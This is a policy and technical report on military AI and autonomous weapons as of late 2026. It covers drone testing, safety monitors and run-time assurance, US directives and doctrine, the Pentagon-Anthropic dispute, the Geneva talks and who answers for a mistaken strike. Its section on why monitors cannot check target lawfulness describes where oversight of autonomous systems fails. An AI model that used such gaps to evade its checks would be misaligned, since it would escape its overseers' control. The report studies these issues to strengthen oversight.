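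*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described the X-62A as lacking real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since addressed the lack of real sensors. In tests that ended in April 2026, the AI used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked onto the T-38, a job that people had done in the dogfights. This is progress in sensing, but finding a jet against the sky is much easier than judging what a person on the ground is doing. At the same time, the school tested stricter rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits that its user sets, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

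### Why a monitor cannot recognise a lawful target

A monitor works best when an instrument can directly measure what the rule limits, and it can guarantee less as rules get further from a simple measurement.

| Rule | What the monitor checks | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above a minimum height | Altimeter and terrain map | A bad map, or a wrong figure for the aircraft's weight |
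| Stay out of a forbidden area | Position | Jammed or false navigation signals |
| Stop attacking at 14:30 | Clock | Very little |
| Do not strike a listed school | Target's position against a database | A school missing from the database |
| Do not strike with a person near the target | A camera and another recognition network | Trees, shadow, too few pixels |
| Strike only a lawful target | Nothing that measures it directly | Missing facts about who the person is and what they are doing |

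Only the first three rules suit a small program that engineers can verify completely. The fourth is just as simple to compute, but that helps little if the record is wrong, as it was for the school at Minab. For the fifth, the monitor needs its own recognition network, which has the same kinds of weakness as the software it checks. A second network could still catch some errors, especially if it used a different sensor and different training data.

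The last rule poses a different kind of problem because a man's status, unlike the aircraft's height, depends on facts that may not be in the picture. A fighter who has surrendered or lies wounded may look the same from above as one who is still fighting. Even a perfect camera would not give the monitor a number to compare with a limit.

One advantage of using monitors on weapons is that a safe backup usually exists, because the aircraft can hold fire. A designer could make it do so whenever conditions seem to be beyond what the software can handle. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes "watchdogs" for spacecraft that compare a network's internal activity with its activity in earlier simulations and flag unfamiliar conditions. A similar monitor on a drone might detect that the ground is now green jungle instead of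 dusty desert. But the monitor is itself a statistical model, and a familiar scene can still contain the wrong person.

### Limits on area and time

Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets are among the most useful controls on it, because a monitor can check position and time much more reliably than identity. Suppose a harmless lorry that the software would mistake for a launcher turns up, on average, once an hour in every 100 square kilometres. A drone searching 100 square kilometres for two hours would encounter two such lorries on average, while a drone searching one square kilometre for ten minutes would have about a one in 600 chance of encountering any.

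People can also inspect a small area before launch. But someone still has to choose the right area, and a tight limit around a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have protected the people living beside it. Jamming can also make a drone's position estimate less accurate. A careful designer would shrink the permitted area by the possible error, so that if the estimate could be off by 500 metres, the estimated position stays at least 500 metres inside the boundary. A time limit can hold even when the drone has lost its position and its link, because the clock needs no outside signal.

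### Records and secure links

The records that could convince another government that a strike was a mistake would also help investigators find the cause. Investigators would also need to know the confidence score behind the label, what the operator approved and whether the link was working. Testers need the same records, because the rule of three is useless if nobody counts the failures. A Reaper can return with its recording, but a one-way attack drone destroys its own, so it has to transmit the important parts before impact. A drone without an antenna cannot transmit anything, but its makers can at least keep a copy of the software and the mission plan.

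The link between aircraft and operator needs protection from interception and false orders as well as jamming. Encryption stops an enemy from reading the video, and authentication lets the aircraft reject orders that did not come from its operator. The aircraft also has to reject old messages, or an enemy could record a genuine order and resend it later. Software updates need a similar check on their source. These measures do not get messages through a jammed link or prevent an operator from ordering an attack on the wrong target.

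### How the Air Force is testing CCAs

CCA testing in 2026 has gone beyond the control demonstrations described earlier. In April, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, rather than test pilots or company engineers, ran a series of YFQ-44A flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. They used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the take-off and assign the aircraft tasks in flight, according to Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone*. In July, airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada practised refuelling the aircraft, loading it with inert missiles and relaunching it. The Air Force's operational test centre observed and collected data through what Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) calls a rapid testing process.

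These exercises mostly concern whether a small crew can keep the aircraft flying. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, another CCA, flew with F-35s and other crewed aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise in June and July (AVweb, *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*). On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, much as the YFQ-44A had done in July (*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

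Emerald Flag, the largest test so far, is about to begin. In early December two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for what will be their first large exercise. According to Báo Mới's *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km*, American aviation authorities limit where and when such drones may fly, and crewed aircraft probably escorted these four. Defense Daily's *USAF Plans Participation of Early CCA Production Aircraft In Emerald Flag* quotes Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, as expecting several kinds of crewed fighter to take part.

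Emerald Flag usually focuses on airborne networks and command and control, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. It should therefore reveal problems that a flight with one fighter and one drone cannot, such as crowded links and two pilots giving orders to the same aircraft. It is less likely to show how often the software identifies the wrong target, because measuring that would take many more trials, with civilian objects mixed in with the targets and opponents free to deceive the software.

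### The April crash

Only one crash in the programme appears to have become public. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed in May.

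The YFQ-42A crashed because of a fault in its newly designed, high-performance autopilot, General Atomics' president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the mission software was not to blame. The crash is a warning about run-time assurance, which depends on a simple, trusted layer beneath the more complex software, because here the basic layer failed. A monitor that relied on the same wrong weight as the autopilot might have failed too.

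The type had been flying since August 2025, but earlier flights had not exposed the fault before the crash. According to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich described the programme as "failing forward" and said the response supported its policy of accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. That is a fair defence for a crash in an empty desert, but it would be less convincing for a fault that appears only in combat.

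### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that people other than those buying a weapon would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. In his memo, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant and argued that it slowed the delivery of weapons.

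The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut did not stop any CCA from flying. But it left fewer people outside the services to object that a test included no jamming, or that 30 trials in snow were too few. AI adds to the work of checking tests because each significant update can raise the same questions again.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. Participants in the counter-drone exercises found that too few lessons were carried from one test to the next, and a single manager could help with this. But a manager responsible for delivering drones cannot replace an independent tester, because the two have different reasons to call a product ready.

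### Updating quickly or waiting for proof

TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* reports that Helfrich prefers an "85 percent solution" today to "a 100 percent solution that never arrives". Ukraine's experience supports him, since a drone whose software is three months behind the enemy's jamming may be nearly useless. In *The AI Test Force*, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a flight test squadron, told Prince that skipping tests shifts all the risk to the troops, while endless testing never delivers what they need. Neither officer mentioned civilians, who also bear the risk of a bad update and have no say in when it goes out.

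Waiting for tests can also harm civilians if the old software makes more mistakes than the new. Suppose a force makes 100 attacks a week, its software picks the wrong target in 2 percent of them, and an update should halve that rate. Testing the update takes ten weeks. The update has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it pick the wrong target in 20 percent of attacks. Assume the tests would catch the flaw, and that the force would return to the old version as soon as anyone noticed the flaw in use. The table shows the average effect of releasing the update at once instead of waiting.

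| | Force notices a flaw after 2 weeks | Force notices a flaw after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes avoided if the update is good | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Mistakes added if it is flawed | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Net mistakes avoided | 7.7 | 0.5 |

With these invented figures, releasing an update early is the better choice, but only barely if the force is slow to notice flaws. Armed forces that record dead civilians as fighters will be slow to notice them, so anyone who wants rapid updates has a strong reason to want good strike investigations too.

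Not every part of the aircraft's software needs to be updated at the same speed. Engineers can test the safety monitor slowly and rarely change it, while updating navigation software every few days to keep up with jamming. A new target-recognition model could first run alongside the old one on live video, without influencing any attack, while analysts check the cases where the two models' results differ. Engineers could then install it on a few aircraft before the whole fleet, keeping the old version ready to restore. Comparing the two models would not catch errors they share, and a force at war may not be able to spare the analysts.

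## Law, military policy and responsibility

Tests can be used to estimate how often an aircraft's software picks the wrong target, but not to decide how many mistakes an army may accept or who is responsible for them. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out that existing international humanitarian law still applies to them. That law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, regardless of which steps they leave to software.

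Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and times that spare civilians, and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules. Most states have also agreed, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to check whether each new weapon is lawful before they use it. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

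### What people can settle before launch

Suppose a drone with terminal guidance attacks an army truck carrying ammunition.

| Duty | What people can settle before launch | What can change during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | That the truck belongs to the enemy army | The lock slips onto a tractor, or the soldiers surrender |
| Proportionality | The value of the ammunition, and how many people are usually nearby | A bus stops beside the truck, or the soldiers unload it |
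| Precautions | Which weapon to use, when, and whether a second aircraft should watch | New information shows that someone should call off the attack |
| Weapons review | Whether the weapon can be used lawfully at all | Nothing, unless someone changes the software |

The law judges people by what they could reasonably have known at the time. A pilot who locks onto a truck when nobody is near it does not break the law just because a woman walks up in the last few seconds. But if the pilot sees her while the link still works, the pilot has to reassess the attack.

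Proportionality is the hardest legal duty to hand to software. A program can count people, but no formula converts a truckload of ammunition into an acceptable number of deaths. A commander can make that judgement in advance by ordering the drone to attack only if it detects nobody within 50 metres of the truck, so that the software only has to count. This works reasonably well while the truck's military value stays the same, but if soldiers unload the ammunition after the drone is launched, an attack that was proportionate at launch may no longer be.

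When the link to a drone is broken, nobody can carry out the duty to call off an attack, because nobody can learn that anything has changed. The better reading is that the duty then applies to the choice of weapon, since a commander could otherwise escape it by choosing a drone without an antenna. Sending such a drone against tanks in an empty wood may be reasonable, particularly if jamming rules out anything else. Sending it to a petrol station in a city is much harder to defend, because people can be expected there at any hour.

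The 1977 protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Whoever decides that software should raise an alert at a confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.9 therefore influences a legal judgement, possibly years before the attack and without a lawyer's involvement.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area consistent with their intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator.

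The US government means "appropriate" to be flexible. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it explained that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Some flexibility is sensible, because a rule strict enough for an attack in a city would leave a ship unable to defend itself against missiles. But it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a breach, since the directive does not specify, for example, whether approving a target in 20 seconds is appropriate.

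Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages. The under secretary for research joins them at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

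Many weapons are exempt. The table applies the rules to aircraft like those described earlier.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Reaper whose crew picks every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A drone with terminal guidance | No | A person selects the target |
| A supervised CCA that fires automatically only at missiles attacking it | No | Defence of deployed unmanned vehicles is exempt |
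| A CCA that also has a mode for choosing its own targets | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough, even if nobody uses it |
| A drone that searches a valley for tanks while a person can stop it | Yes | Supervision alone does not exempt an attacking weapon |
| Maven, when it nominates targets | Presumably not | The directive covers weapon systems only |

The last row shows the most important gap. At Minab, even a perfect review of the missile would not have revealed the outdated record that put the school on the target list. This is the best argument for CSIS's proposal to treat the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

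Nightly software updates raise another difficulty because someone must repeatedly decide whether the modified weapon needs a new senior review. It needs one only if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. An update that smooths a jet's turns would hardly require a review, but one that adds a new class of vehicle to attack probably would.

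The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress must now be told of any waiver, and stresses that US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Tan interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise offensive autonomous weapons. Tan knows of no report to the contrary, but also of no direct official statement that none are in use.

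Human Rights Watch called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense said it helped weapon developers because it clarified the process without adding major new limits.

### Has the directive been revised?

On 5 June 2026 the White House set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which expired on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. The defence secretary has to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so the committees may know more than the public.

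Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias were described earlier, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he was less worried about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that humans make the decision to use force.

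Policies also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The division that teaches these principles had filled 3 of its 10 posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because monitoring would reveal when a model that works in desert fails in jungle.

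### "Always in the loop"

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but has not been published. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV carried their account.

The doctrine's chapter on the future describes a move from today's systems, in which a person starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and mentions serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

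Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement leaves open which decisions count as critical. It can be consistent with the chapter, because the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. In the future that the doctrine expects, however, a person would monitor actions that AI has started. That person would be on the loop rather than in it, so the official's "always" would not hold.

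Another official went further and told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive does not require this, though it may be true in practice. Most of the directive's review process exists for weapons that can select targets without a human operator.

### The June memorandum

The White House memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A drone that chooses its own targets could meet that definition if someone could watch it and intervene in time.

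The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders answerable "at every level of command", but for obligations that mostly concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. The memorandum mentions civilians abroad elsewhere, in a sentence about precise operations that minimise harm to them. Existing law still protects those civilians, but the memorandum adds little to that protection.

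The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, block or significantly alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. One such company was already in open conflict with the Pentagon.

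### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used the models in operations against Iran. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions".

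Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. It also argued that no laws or regulations yet cover the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the military might come to rely on a model and then be unable to use it in an emergency.

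Michael's concern is reasonable. A company cannot easily judge a secret mission in progress, and its terms may be unclear in important cases. For example, staff might hesitate over whether a jet that automatically shoots at incoming missiles is "fully autonomous". Voters can also remove a government but not a company's management. But "any lawful use" limits the military only as much as the law does, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

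The two safeguards also rest on different grounds. Tests could in principle show that a model has become reliable enough for a certain task, though not whether a person should still decide. Better models, by contrast, make the surveillance problem worse. The Baltimore ruling depended on how much can be deduced from many individually harmless observations, and a language model can combine far more records than a team of detectives. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so what it permits depends on laws that Anthropic considers out of date. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, likewise argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to such protections.

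Claude works inside Maven, not on board a drone, so the dispute is mostly about what the Pentagon may do later. If a person is always in the loop, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would change little for the Pentagon today, but the targeting doctrine explains why it would not want to be bound by one.

### Congress and a new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting some of these rules into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, approved in June, would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would need ways to supervise and stop a system, which would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would make the directive's review process law, so that a new defence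 secretary could not simply drop it. It would still permit autonomous weapons, but would bar autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

Those records and incident data would probably help civilians more than another definition of judgement. However, Congress still had to negotiate the final bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

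On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) sets 7 January as the deadline for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

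The president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress is far from certain to pass it.

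A single headquarters could make responsibility clearer, since one commander would answer for training and equipment. But the approved mission focuses on building cheap unmanned forces quickly, and the Senate's version of such a command would also have authority over operational testing, so the same commander would oversee both delivery and testing.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states told a group of government experts to develop an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

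That falls short of what many governments wanted. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries supporting a treaty during the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

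The two countries had also weakened the draft that the experts will work from, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. They got a requirement removed that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The draft also lost its requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably". Missile defence may leave no time for verification, but the draft could have made an exception for it. Dropping predictability is harder to justify, because a commander who cannot predict a weapon's behaviour cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful.

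Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it called a missed opportunity. The committee wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The American case against a ban, made in a 2018 paper, is that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

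The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows why the restrictions on autonomous weapons matter as much as the ban on those that target people. Investigators say it was looking for propane tanks, so the ban would not have covered it, but a rule keeping autonomous weapons away from populated areas would have. Either rule would be difficult to enforce against drones that, like the Kargu-2, can fly with or without a human pilot.

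Supporters could leave the consensus process and negotiate through the General Assembly. Governments did something similar with landmines in the 1990s, and most of the world joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. By early 2026, five European countries near Russia had left the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise change the conduct of many states but not of those with the largest arsenals.

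### Other countries' policies

The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as the American one. Ukraine's rules are stricter in practice because they require a person to confirm an attack.

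China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It described such weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone with a working stop command would not fit that description, so China could support the ban and still use nearly any autonomous weapon an army would want.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

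Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody can be held responsible when a machine makes the mistake. The earlier example of the farmer's lorry can test this argument. Software labels the lorry's irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, an operator approves the target after 20 seconds, and the drone kills the driver.

The operator is the easiest person to identify. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an operator who recognized the pipes and fired anyway may have committed one, while an operator who honestly believed the label probably did not. A military can still punish an honest mistake as negligence, for instance if the operator skipped a required check with a second camera. But an operator with 20 seconds and only one picture may have had no further check to make.

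A commander is criminally responsible for war crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and did nothing. The rule requires a crime by a subordinate, which leaves a gap here because the operator made an honest mistake and software cannot commit a crime. The commander can still be at fault for their own decisions. If earlier reports showed that the software mistook farm vehicles for launchers, and the commander sent the aircraft over farmland at harvest time and allowed 20 seconds per target, the driver's death was a foreseeable result of that order.

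Tan gives a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible, because the order covered a formation that no longer existed. Instructions for what the drones should do if the tanks had scattered would have removed much of this uncertainty.

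The developer might have left farm vehicles out of the training images. American courts largely protect a contractor that built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that concealed bad test results would have a much weaker defence. The officials who accepted the software share the fault if they saw bad test results and deployed it anyway.

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty, and whether the error came from the operator, the database or the software. In practice, the driver's family may not find a court that will hear their case, and they may never learn which aircraft was involved. The state may pay without admitting fault, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner.

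So the claim is wrong about states and too strong about people. An honest mistake may leave nobody guilty of a crime, but this was true long before AI. People made all the known mistakes in the 2021 Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished nobody. But armies and agencies can discipline people when they want to. The CIA, for example, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others for the wrong address that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

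AI makes it even harder to assign responsibility for errors, mainly by dividing the fault among more people. The person who labelled the training images, the official who accepted the tests, the commander who set the pace and the operator who pressed the button may each have been only slightly careless. Without records of what the software detected and what each person saw, each can plausibly blame another.

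### Human control and human command

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over attacks. States have not agreed on a definition, but the term usually means that a person understands the particular attack well enough to judge it and has the time and means to stop it. "Meaningful human command" requires less human involvement at the moment of attack. A commander sets the purpose, area, duration, kinds of target and conditions for stopping in advance, and takes responsibility for what follows.

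Command is the more realistic standard when an operator has no time to intervene or no communications link to the weapon. A naval officer who switches on a missile defence in open sea can know enough beforehand to answer for every shot. The standard is much weaker for a drone searching a town for two hours, because the commander cannot foresee who will walk past. Meaningful command therefore depends largely on tight limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. The American standard is closer to command than to control, since a considered decision to deploy a weapon can satisfy it.

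An army can satisfy a requirement for human control only on paper. A reviewer with 36 seconds per nomination makes 800 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If 1 percent of the nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer approves four wrong nominations a day under their own name. The army can then report that a human approved every strike, while no complaint names the commander who set the pace. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

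A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. That is right as far as it goes, but who could have prevented the mistake matters more than which of the two is named first. An investigator could ask what information the operator had besides the software's label, what happened to operators who refused targets, and who decided how many targets they had to review. If another careful operator in the same position would have approved the same strike, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed or ordered that way of working.
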